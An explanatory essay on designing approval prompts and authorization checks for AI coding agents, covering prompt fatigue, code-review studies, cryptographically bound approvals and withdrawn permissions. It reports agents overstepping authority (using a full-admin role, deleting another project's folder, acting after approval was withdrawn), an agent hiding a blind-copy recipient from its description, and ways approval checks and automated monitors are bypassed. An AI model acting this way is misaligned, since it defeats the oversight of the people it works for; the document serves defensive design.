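Once software has found the release's four effects, the product's designers must decide how many approval prompts to show. Separate prompts would let the developer refuse only the email, but she might catch fewer problems overall as the number of prompts grew. Without an experiment comparing a single prompt with separate ones, a rough calculation is the best place to start.

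### Eighty prompts or twenty

In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose the rate is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The developer works through 20 tasks with four effects each, and exactly one of the 80 effects, chosen at random, is harmful.

If every effect has its own prompt, her average chance of refusing the harmful one is

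`(50 × 17% + 30 × 5%) ÷ 80 = 12.5%`

If each task has one prompt that lists all four effects, she answers only 20 prompts and her refusal rate stays at 17%. But she may overlook an effect that appears among three others. Let q be the chance that the harmful effect is as noticeable in the bundle as it would be alone, and assume that otherwise she misses it. She then refuses it with probability 17% × q, which exceeds the 12.5% from splitting only if q is above about 0.74.

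The break-even point depends heavily on how long the session is.

| Tasks | Separate prompts | Caught with separate prompts | Caught with bundles | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 17% | 17% × q | 1.00 |
| 20 | 80 | 12.5% | 17% × q | 0.74 |
| 50 | 200 | 8% | 17% × q | 0.47 |
| 100 | 400 | 6.5% | 11% × q | 0.59 |

In a session of ten tasks, the reviewer sees no more than 50 prompts whether approvals are bundled or split, so bundling has no advantage. Bundling helps most in sessions of about 50 tasks, because in longer sessions she passes 50 prompts even with bundles.

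Attention probably declines gradually rather than dropping suddenly after the fiftieth prompt. If the catch rate fell in a straight line from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts, the break-even q for 20 tasks would be 0.60 instead of 0.74. Some people would also respond to 80 prompts by switching them off. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users who let their agents run everything accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. If one person in five switched off the prompts when they were separate, the average catch rate would fall from 12.5% to 10%, and the break-even q from 0.74 to 0.59.

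The most doubtful assumption is that a prompt with four effects tires people no more than a prompt with one. Anthropic's figures track the number of prompts, not how much people had to read. If people tire from the reading rather than the number of prompts, 20 long prompts could tire them as much as 80 short ones, and splitting would be better whenever q was below 1. The catch rates also come from clearly dangerous commands, whereas many users would want a mass email sent.

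The calculation also counts refusing a bundle as a complete success, even though refusing would also stop the developer's release. She might therefore approve the bundle even if she notices the email, which would have the same effect as a lower q.

Nobody has measured q for approval prompts, but an experiment on code review gives a rough idea of it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a code change with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last, and some of them saw the files in the opposite order. When the file with one of the defects came first, 34 of 56 people found that defect, but when it came last, 18 of 50 did. For the other defect, the figures were 26 of 50 and 24 of 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

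Moving a defect from first to last therefore multiplied its chance of detection by 0.59 in one case and 0.82 in the other, on either side of the break-even value of 0.74. These ratios compare two positions within a bundle, not a bundle with a separate review, so they can't settle whether to split an approval. They do suggest listing the most serious effect first, which is easy to do. Reviewers may not realise they need this help, since almost three quarters of the participants denied that position had affected them.

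### Separating only the serious effects

As a compromise between one prompt and four, a product could ask separately about any effect that is irreversible or reaches people outside the company, and combine the rest. If each of the 20 tasks has one such effect, the developer answers two prompts per task, or 40 in total, and stays within the first 50.

| Design | Prompts | Chance of catching the serious effect | Chance of catching each other effect |
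|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect separate | 80 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One bundle per task | 20 | 17% × q | 17% × q |
| Serious effect separate, others bundled | 40 | 17% | 17% × q |

For the serious effect, this mixed design does better than separating everything, and at least as well as a single bundle whatever q is. For the other effects, it matches the single bundle. If q is only 0.5, the developer catches 8.5% of harmful ordinary effects, compared with 12.5% if everything is separated, but she can usually undo those effects.

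The advantage disappears if too many effects count as serious. With two serious effects per task, there are 60 prompts and the catch rate falls to 15%. With three, there are 80 prompts again, and the mixed design is the same as separating everything. The release would have three if every effect that reaches outsiders counted as serious, because the upload, the deployment and the email all do. A rule that separates every outward-facing effect is therefore too broad for this kind of work.

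Even at the best rate here, people approve about five in six serious effects. Splitting prompts well is worthwhile, but it can't make up for how rarely people refuse anything.

### Evidence from code review

Programmers usually review each other's changes before merging them, so they also have to approve bundles. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) inspected 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 17% dealt with more than one issue. They then wrote software to split such changes into parts that each dealt with one issue.

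They tested it on 18 computer science students. Each student reviewed six changes in the usual file-by-file layout and six divided by issue, and answered questions about what the changes did. The students averaged 9.40 points on the divided changes and 7.94 on the others. Reviewing the divided changes took about five minutes longer in total, but that difference could be due to chance.

The students used a website that listed all the parts of a change together, so the result supports clear grouping within one prompt at least as much as it supports separate prompts. Tao and Kim also used only changes that their software had divided the way people would. The software did this for 54 of the 78 composite changes they had found. They left testing what happens when software splits a change that belongs together for later work.

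*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code, with three planted defects. Half received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two separate ones.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
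| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 831 s | 759 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Screen recordings showed that people given two pull requests opened more of the related code, and di Biase and colleagues think this made them more accurate. For an agent's user, a false alarm means refusing a harmless action, so splitting approvals might prevent some unnecessary refusals even if it doesn't help users catch more harmful actions. With only 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the number of defects found.

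Participants in both experiments reviewed small changes with fresh attention. Reviewers of AI-written code work under more pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Since AI-assisted coding began, 60% of respondents had seen more pull requests that were too large, and 13% fewer. Keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Splitting large pull requests would make each one smaller but would add to the number of reviews.

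Many agent-written changes may get little human attention in any case. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%. A person took part in a recorded review of about 16%. Some maintainers probably looked without commenting, so the share that a person looked at is likely higher.

Very small changes may also have problems. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. It was for over 60% of files from pull requests that changed two or three files, 35% from those that changed ten, and over 59% from those that changed more than twenty. They suggest that a reviewer of a tiny change may lack the context to judge it. Each extra file in a pull request also reduced a given file's odds of receiving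 any comment by 8.7%, so ten extra files would reduce them by about 60%.

The bug figures are a crude measure because they cover only files changed again in the next pull request. Small pull requests may also contain riskier work. Rahman and colleagues warn against aiming for ten files. Their advice to keep related changes together also makes sense for approval prompts, because "Upload the package?" is hard to answer without knowing that the upload is part of a release.

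Small changes can work well when the task is small. At Bloomberg, the coding agent in *Pomona* (2026) wrote deliberately small pull requests, mostly to fix violations of style rules. Reviewers accepted 32 of 39. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, because the agent had run twice before anyone reviewed its earlier work. The team later set a limit of 100 changed lines, which an automatic check enforces. If a bundle contained too many serious effects, a harness could similarly send it back to the agent.

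### Which effects to separate

An effect should have its own approval question if the person might reasonably refuse it while approving the rest. This is more likely if the effect is irreversible, reaches other people, spends money, discloses data or isn't needed for the task. An effect that the task doesn't need is the easiest to refuse separately, and a mistake does the most harm if that effect is also irreversible.

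Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, uses a similar list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting others. Weakening security also belongs on a list for approval prompts, because later checks may no longer catch anything if an action switches off logging or changes the agent's own permissions.

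The main reason to keep effects together under one approval is that one can't sensibly happen without the other. If only one effect depends on the other, the dependent effect can come later with its own approval request.

| Effect of the release | Reasons to separate it | Reasons to keep it with the rest | Where to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Almost none while it stays on the company's machines | Records what the release contains | Shared prompt |
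| Upload | Discloses files to the public; only partly reversible | It is what "publish" most naturally means | Shared prompt, listed first |
| Deployment | Reaches every visitor | The site runs on the package, and the company can restore the old version | Shared prompt, unless the company often updates the site later |
| Email | Irreversible; reaches 1,200 people; the release works without it | None | Separate prompt, after the release has succeeded |

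If the company moved the email step out of the script, the developer would see two prompts. The first would be for uploading version 2.4 to the public registry, deploying it to the live site and committing the edited files. The second would appear after those steps had succeeded, and would be for emailing 1,200 customers about the release. If she had already gone home, the email would wait until morning, which is better than announcing a release that failed.

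This grouping can change. If a scan found the database password in the package, the upload would no longer be a routine part of the release, and the harness should stop and ask about that file before doing anything else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable, so that people don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a request. If the developer refuses the email, the agent might announce the release on the customer forum instead. A refusal therefore has to cover the effect, however the agent might produce it.

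### Reusing an approval within limits

The developer may not want to answer the same two questions at every release. A standing approval would avoid that, but an ordinary one can cover much more than she intended. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, reuses an approval only for calls that stay within limits the user has chosen.

It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. If φ is the new call and φ′ is an earlier approval, ConLeash allows the call without asking when

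`φ ⊑ φ′`

which means that φ is no broader than φ′ in any of the four properties. Suppose someone lets an agent search the folder `/project/sales/`. Later searches in that folder run without a prompt, but a search of `/home/` goes beyond the approval, so ConLeash asks again. With a plain "always allow" for the search tool, both would run. People can also state fixed prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from the project to outsiders, which override any approval.

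The researchers had 16 people do three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt. Participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited "always allow" in 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through without asking because an earlier approval covered them, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it.

If the same share applied to the 80 separate prompts in the calculation, about 46 would remain, few enough to keep the catch rate at 17%. That would remove much of the case for bundling. But the tasks in the study were short, and real work may be more or less repetitive. These figures also show what people chose and liked, not whether they refused more unwanted actions. Before the study, only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, so some may have picked limited grants to make the prompts stop, as they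 had with unlimited ones.

ConLeash relies on a language model to work out the four properties, and mistakes there can cause unnecessary or missed prompts. ConLeash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". For the release, a grant that named the registry wouldn't cover the mailing service. But if the developer chose a broader option that allowed writing to the public internet, it could cover both the upload and the email.

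### Small approvals that add up

Splitting can also hide an effect that would have been obvious in a bundle. Suppose the mailing service accepts at most 100 addresses per call. To reach every customer, the agent makes 12 calls, each with the prompt "Email 100 customers?" The developer might approve the first one as a trial and the rest out of habit. She might have refused if a single prompt had shown the total of 1,200.

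Each prompt would be accurate, and the approver could refuse any of them, but none would show the total, because no single call contains it. The same could happen with spending, if an agent rents a dozen cheap servers one at a time, or with disclosures. A customer's postcode, birth date and employer may each be harmless to share with a supplier, but together they could identify the customer.

Limited grants don't solve this on their own. ConLeash tracks sensitive data across calls, so it can block an agent that reads a private file, compresses it and emails the archive, even if the person allowed each tool. But none of its four properties is an amount, so an approval that covers one email to 100 customers also covers the other 11.

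What's needed is a running total. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts in successive calls, and B is the limit the person has set, the harness can keep going without another question as long as

`x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B`

When the next call would exceed B, it asks again and shows the total so far. With a limit of 200 recipients, the developer would get a prompt at the third call: "This would bring the total to 300 of 1,200 customers." Someone still has to decide what to count and over what period, since a monthly spending limit catches spending that a per-task limit misses. The agent's sub-agents also have to share one counter, or each could use the full limit.

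### Letting software answer most of the prompts

Every design in the calculation misses at least 83% of harmful effects, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and didn't get worse as sessions went on. Given those figures, it is hard to justify having people keep answering 80 prompts a day. If software handled most actions, people might also pay more attention to the few remaining prompts.

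Automated review can catch some kinds of overreach as well as obvious danger. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the review detected that Claude was trying to use a role with full administrative control. The review system receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

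The check does worse when the request is vague. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Someone had refused or flagged each of the 52 actions, so the test couldn't include overreach that nobody noticed.

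Critics of automated review reply that someone must still decide what the user wants. A user who says "Let's get 2.4 out" hasn't said whether to email the customers. The email isn't dangerous in itself, and it would be right at a company that announces every release. A more capable model could guess better from past releases, but they provide little evidence if none of them included an email step.

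To measure this gap, the ConLeash researchers replayed 50 real work sessions and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had already approved. Auto mode allowed 285 of them, including one in which an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. ConLeash detected 278. The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers used its own definition of a limit to mark the calls, and the developers may have wanted many of those calls. *Options, Not Clicks* acknowledges that auto mode, which judges whether an action is risky, isn't designed to track what a person has approved.

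In code review, people's work seems to shift towards such questions as software takes over the rest. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review. Most (71%) said their reviewing had moved towards design and intent, and 56% were spending more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. Those who used AI had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, but they may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded, so this doesn't show that AI failed to help.

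Users can decide what they want before an approval prompt appears, and they often decide badly at the prompt. In Yan's study of standing rules, participants approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The developer could say what she wants earlier, in the request or in a plan. If she had typed "get 2.4 out and tell the customers", the agent would hardly need to ask whether to send the email, though she might still want to read it first.

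## How can the approval be held to exactly what was shown?

Suppose the developer gets an accurate prompt for the first part of her release, covering the upload, the deployment and the commit. The prompt protects her only if the harness then runs the release she approved, with no changes made since. Digital signatures and bank payments had the same problem before AI agents did.

### Two older rules

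The principle "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, requires the document on a signer's screen to match the one her key signs. The cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen wrote about it in 1998, and it was later applied in clear signing.

Strictly speaking, nobody can meet this requirement. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out that a signer never sees the bits she signs, only one possible representation of them. For instance, a contract with an automatic date field can show one date when she signs and another a year later, although the file is identical. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, add that the integrity of an ordinary computer is extremely difficult to assess, so signing on one is untrustworthy in principle. Their method directly covers only plain ASCII documents, a narrow format that leaves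 fewer ways for what the screen shows to differ from what is signed.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to the amount and the payee. The bank must make the customer aware of both, and changing either one invalidates her approval code, which the bank may accept only once. If she agrees to pay a plumber €50, a thief who intercepts the code can't use it to send himself €5,000. The Commission says it requires the code to be tied to the payment because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. The bank must also protect the details on her screen from tampering. The code can be a one-time password or a digital signature, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018).

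The regulation also requires that when a payer approves a batch of payments, the code be specific to the total amount and the named payees. The code apparently needn't record how much each payee gets, so it alone wouldn't reveal that one payee's €10 had been swapped with another's €1,000. EU governments formally adopted a new payments package on 29 October 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, but its regulation will apply only 18 to 21 months after publication.

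Weng gives two reasons why WYSIWYS is harder to achieve for agents. First, a hardware wallet protects its owner from other software on her computer, but an agent that may be compromised often writes the approval prompt itself. Second, a bank transfer is easy to describe once software has decoded it, but an agent's action may be a shell command deliberately written to hide what it does.

### From the call to the approval

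Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply both older rules to agents. They built a gateway called ASU that runs on a different machine from the agent and makes the agent's consequential tool calls on its behalf. An approval works like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, with an explanation if it likes. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, with full file paths, lower-case email addresses and a fixed order of fields. It adds the user, the session and an expiry time, and leaves the explanation out.
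2. It computes a digest of the standard form, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the form changes.
3. It stores the call, builds an approval card from the standard form and sends the card to the user's phone without passing it through the agent.
4. If the user approves, her phone signs a value computed from the digest, the approval's own identifier and a random number. The signing key is a passkey, which stays on the phone.
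5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile resubmitted the call with different arguments, the gateway refuses and runs nothing.

The digest is

`h = SHA-256(standard form of the call)`

where SHA-256 is a widely used public function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result, so a signature on `h` is in effect a signature on one call.

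The standard form matters because computers can write the same call in many ways. A comparable Microsoft design writes some decimal numbers in Python's own style. Kodathala and colleagues found that a checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This mistake is fairly harmless because the checker would reject a good approval rather than accept a bad one, but the user would have to answer again.

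The gateway needed only about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that required approval and about as long to verify the user's answer.

A valid signature proves that the user's phone signed for a particular payment, but not that she understood it. The phone doesn't display the value it signs, so the user relies on the approval page to show the matching card, and she has to read that card. Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. When they removed the assumption that the user decides based on the card, Tamarin found that the agent could describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice" and get it approved. The signature was still valid and still matched the payment.

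### Where toolkits and products fall short

Most developers build agents with a toolkit that includes a way to pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of these toolkits and could measure in eight of them whether an approval was tied to the action that ran. In four of those eight, the action could change between approval and execution.

LangGraph and Agno save the paused call and later run whatever arguments the saved copy contains, so a program that can resume the agent can change the arguments and pass on a plain "approve". Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the calling program supplies. In CrewAI, one hook can alter a call that an earlier hook approved. The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval step for running code and the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit all passed. Google's toolkit rejected five mismatched confirmations but would run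 altered arguments if someone changed them in its session database.

In five toolkits, an approval could also work twice if someone resumed the agent from an earlier saved state. For the developer's release, that could mean a second email to 1,200 customers. These tests cover the toolkits' default behavior, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. The tests also required a program with access to the agent's saved state or its hooks, so they don't show how often an approved action changes in practice. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

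Finished products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed faults in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the prompt didn't display or the same command in a different folder. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it covered had changed. For example, one product would run an approved `sh ./script.sh` even if someone had rewritten the script after the approval. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are in other products.

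### An approval card for version 2.4

The following card is for the first of the developer's two prompts, assuming the company has replaced the release script with a release tool that lists its steps and has moved the email to a separate tool.

| Text on the card | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Publish version "2.4" to the public registry and the live site? | The stored call |
| 1. Upload package "shopkit" to the public registry. Anyone can download it, and the company can't recall downloaded copies. | The stored call and the company's description of the tool |
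| 2. Deploy to the live site, replacing version "2.3". The company can restore "2.3". | The stored call and the site's current state |
| 3. Commit 14 edited files. (Show files) | The stored call and the project folder |
| Warning: `notes.txt` has not been in any earlier release. | A comparison with version 2.3 |
| Warning: the deployment runs a compiled program that could not be inspected. | The analyser |
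| Not covered: email to customers. The agent must ask separately. | The company's policy |
| Requested in session 41. Valid once, until 16:40. Fingerprint 7c1e…a904. | The gateway |
| Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false): "Routine release, all tests pass." | The agent |
| Approve once / Refuse | The gateway |

Several details follow the rules that Kodathala and colleagues set for their cards. Values from the call appear in quotation marks, so the user can tell them from the card's own wording. The title names every destination. The card puts argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section with a fixed prefix. Otherwise, the agent could name an argument "Verified by" and make it look like a label. The card also makes invisible characters visible and shortens long runs of blanks, because these could push a dangerous command off the screen. The agent's explanation stays collapsed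 until the user opens it.

Only some of this text comes from the call. The call contains the package's name and version, but not the fact that nobody can recall a download. Someone at the company had to write that description, and if it is wrong or out of date, the card will be too. If the agent had instead asked to run `./release.sh`, a card built from the call alone would show the script's name and a correct fingerprint, but none of the script's effects.

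### Cards judged by language models

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether such cards help approvers. They used 15 language models from nine vendors as the approvers, because some products already let a model answer approval requests. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked a little suspicious.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address but doesn't mention the copy in its description of the action. All 15 models approved the request when given only that description, but all refused when given a card built from the actual call, which listed both recipients.

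Across the whole test, the card raised the share of harmful requests the models refused from 30% to 98%. It also made them refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had filled the messages with placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description, and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the models would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests.

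The improvement is so large partly because many descriptions gave the models nothing to object to. One harmful and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. The 98% shows that models usually object to a suspicious recipient or amount once they can see it. No people took part, and they may do much worse. In Hossain's experiment, participants who saw the exact arguments still approved 43% of unsafe requests, though most of those were unsafe because of what the agent had done earlier.

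It is unclear whether the card should include the agent's explanation. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. But the researchers also simulated a person who believes the agent's text whenever it is on screen. In a set of attacks in which the agent lied about its action, 54% succeeded against this simulated person with or without the card, compared with 5% when the card omitted the explanation. This result largely follows from how the researchers defined the simulated person, so it isn't evidence about real users. Still, it is a good reason to hide the explanation by default, since a user in a hurry might read only the friendliest sentence on the card.

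Moving the card to a phone made no measurable difference. A card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version also offered to "allow similar" actions. The experiments never tampered with the computer's display, so they didn't test the kind of attack a phone could protect against. A phone should help when an attacker controls the computer's display, as in the Bybit theft, where the signers saw misleading information in their own interface.

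### Binding the call does not bind its effects

Wang, whose git hook added scratch notes to an approved commit, also built a defence called Approval Token. It ties each approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope of the permission and an expiry time. Before each call, a small program recomputes a cryptographic code from the call's details and blocks the call if it finds no matching, unexpired token. Wang replayed 118 recorded runs from his earlier tests to see which failures the token would have prevented.

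| Failure | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The agent used an approval from an earlier session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A git hook added the scratch notes to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approved test command started a program that read a file the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

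The token stopped approvals from passing to other agents and sessions, but it did almost nothing about the effects of hooks and child processes (programs that the approved program starts). It prevented only one of the nine commits, because the agent in that run had added a harmless `&& git status` to the approved command and the token required an exact match. In a live test, the token correctly accepted the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, and the hook added the notes as before.

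There are also reasons to be somewhat cautious about the two zeros. Wang simulated the "earlier session" by giving the token a made-up session number. He ran six more live tests of these two failures, and the token blocked the call in all six, but the agent didn't finish its task in any of them. He didn't test whether the token would let through a properly approved sub-agent. The prototype also kept its secret key in a file that the agent could have opened.

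In Wang's notation, a call c run in an environment σ has effects E(c, σ). A token or digest fixes c but not σ. Suppose the developer approves `./release.sh` at 16:10 and a colleague adds a line to the script at 16:15. The command hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, and the harness runs the new line too.

The company could prevent this by including a digest of the script in the standard form of the call. The colleague's edit would then cancel the approval, and the developer would have to answer again. But Wang notes that checking for changes would have caught none of his cases, because the hook was already in the project when he granted the permission. Catching them would have required software that examined the project's hooks and scripts before anyone approved the command, which he didn't attempt. Such software would face the usual limits on predicting what a program will do.

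Restricting the approved call may be more practical. If the release ran in a sandbox that could reach only the package registry and the website's host, the email would fail whether or not any software had predicted it. But the sandbox would still allow anything the script did at those two addresses, including uploading the wrong files.

Santos-Grueiro's stricter system, Context-to-Execution Integrity, requires three kinds of authority for the same recorded action: for its protected details (such as the recipient or file path), for its effect, and for running it at all. Because shell commands, code changes and install hooks can change what other software does, each needs authorisation for its exact effect, unless a checker for that kind of action can limit what it does. In 400 coding episodes, he observed no unauthorised action getting past the system, and the agents safely completed 231 of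 the tasks. The result depends on the quality of the checkers, which someone has to write for each kind of action.

### Checking again when the effect becomes permanent

An approval can also stop being valid before the agent uses it. Suppose the developer approves the deployment at 16:10, learns that version 2.4 crashes on older phones, and withdraws her approval at 16:12 while the agent is still preparing. The package is the same one she approved, so its digest matches, and a service that checks only the package would deploy it.

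In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval at the moment the effect becomes permanent, which he calls commit-time authorization. ("Commit" here means making any change final, not only recording files in git.) The service about to make the change checks that:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts it depended on still hold, for instance that the live site still runs version 2.3;
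- any earlier steps it depended on have finished;
- the request matches the approved effect exactly;
- nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that led to the request.

One approval has to pass all five checks. If J stands for one approval together with its supporting evidence, the rule is

`authorised = there is some J that passes every check`

A single approval must meet every condition. Suppose the developer approves one build of version 2.4. The agent then produces a second build, and she approves that too but later withdraws the second approval. If the service checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches the current build, the first approval satisfies one check and the second satisfies the other, even though she has withdrawn her approval of the current build.

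The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. If it checks first and acts a moment later, someone can withdraw the approval in between. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, programs that rechecked the approval just before acting still let changes through when someone withdrew the approval after the recheck.

A single step is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, a pass for one exact effect that works once and soon expires. If the reservation lasts for a time τ, and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the other service can use it at most

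`τ + 2ε`

after issue. During that time, withdrawing the approval no longer stops the action. A short reservation makes this gap smaller, but a slow service may not manage to use it in time. In a test with 16 simultaneous requests sent from a single program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, though most did when each request had its own program.

### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

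Services would have less need to check if agents reliably noticed such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do by telling agents they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then altering one of these partway through the task. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model faced 36 alterations in each of these three setups. The table shows how many times each model went ahead without authority.

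| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, also stopped when it got a notice and usually went ahead without one, though its provider blocked many of the runs. The first column is partly unfair to the agents, because they had no way to detect some of the changes. But in 14 of the 36 cases, they could have found the change with their ordinary tools for reading data, and the other four models still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14.

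Notices help and take little effort to send, but they can't replace a check by the service, because someone may withdraw the approval after the agent has read its last message. In another test, GPT, Sonnet and Fable agents fixed bugs and published the results. When the publishing service didn't check approvals, all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn went out, and the code in each had passed its tests. When the service did check, none went out. In 11 of 12 cases the agents instead published to a test site, for which they had separate permission and instructions.

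### When strict binding breaks a bundle

Binding an approval tightly can block approved steps when one approval covers several of them. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, all five models asked for two changes to a support ticket at once, and both changes were approved while the ticket was at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the second approval was out of date and the service refused the second change. Without the version check, LangChain made both changes.

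The developer's release could fail the same way. Her approval might depend on the state of the project, which changes as soon as the agent commits the files. The company would have to bind the upload to the state it expects after the commit, or the release would stop halfway and need her approval again.

Checking too many facts has a similar drawback, because it causes unnecessary refusals, and each one can become another prompt. In the same tests, changing a part of the ticket that the agent hadn't read led to three or four refusals per model. Computing time is a much smaller problem, since Santos-Grueiro's checking program added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

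The method also can't detect a change in a fact that nobody thought to include, or control an effect that bypasses the service making the check. If the agent has the company's password for the mailing service, it can send the email without going through the gateway, so the company would have to keep that password in the gateway.

Even then, the mailing list could grow after the developer approves the email, and the gateway can't lock a list that belongs to another company's service. It would be safer for the gateway to store the 1,200 addresses when it builds the card and send the email only to those.
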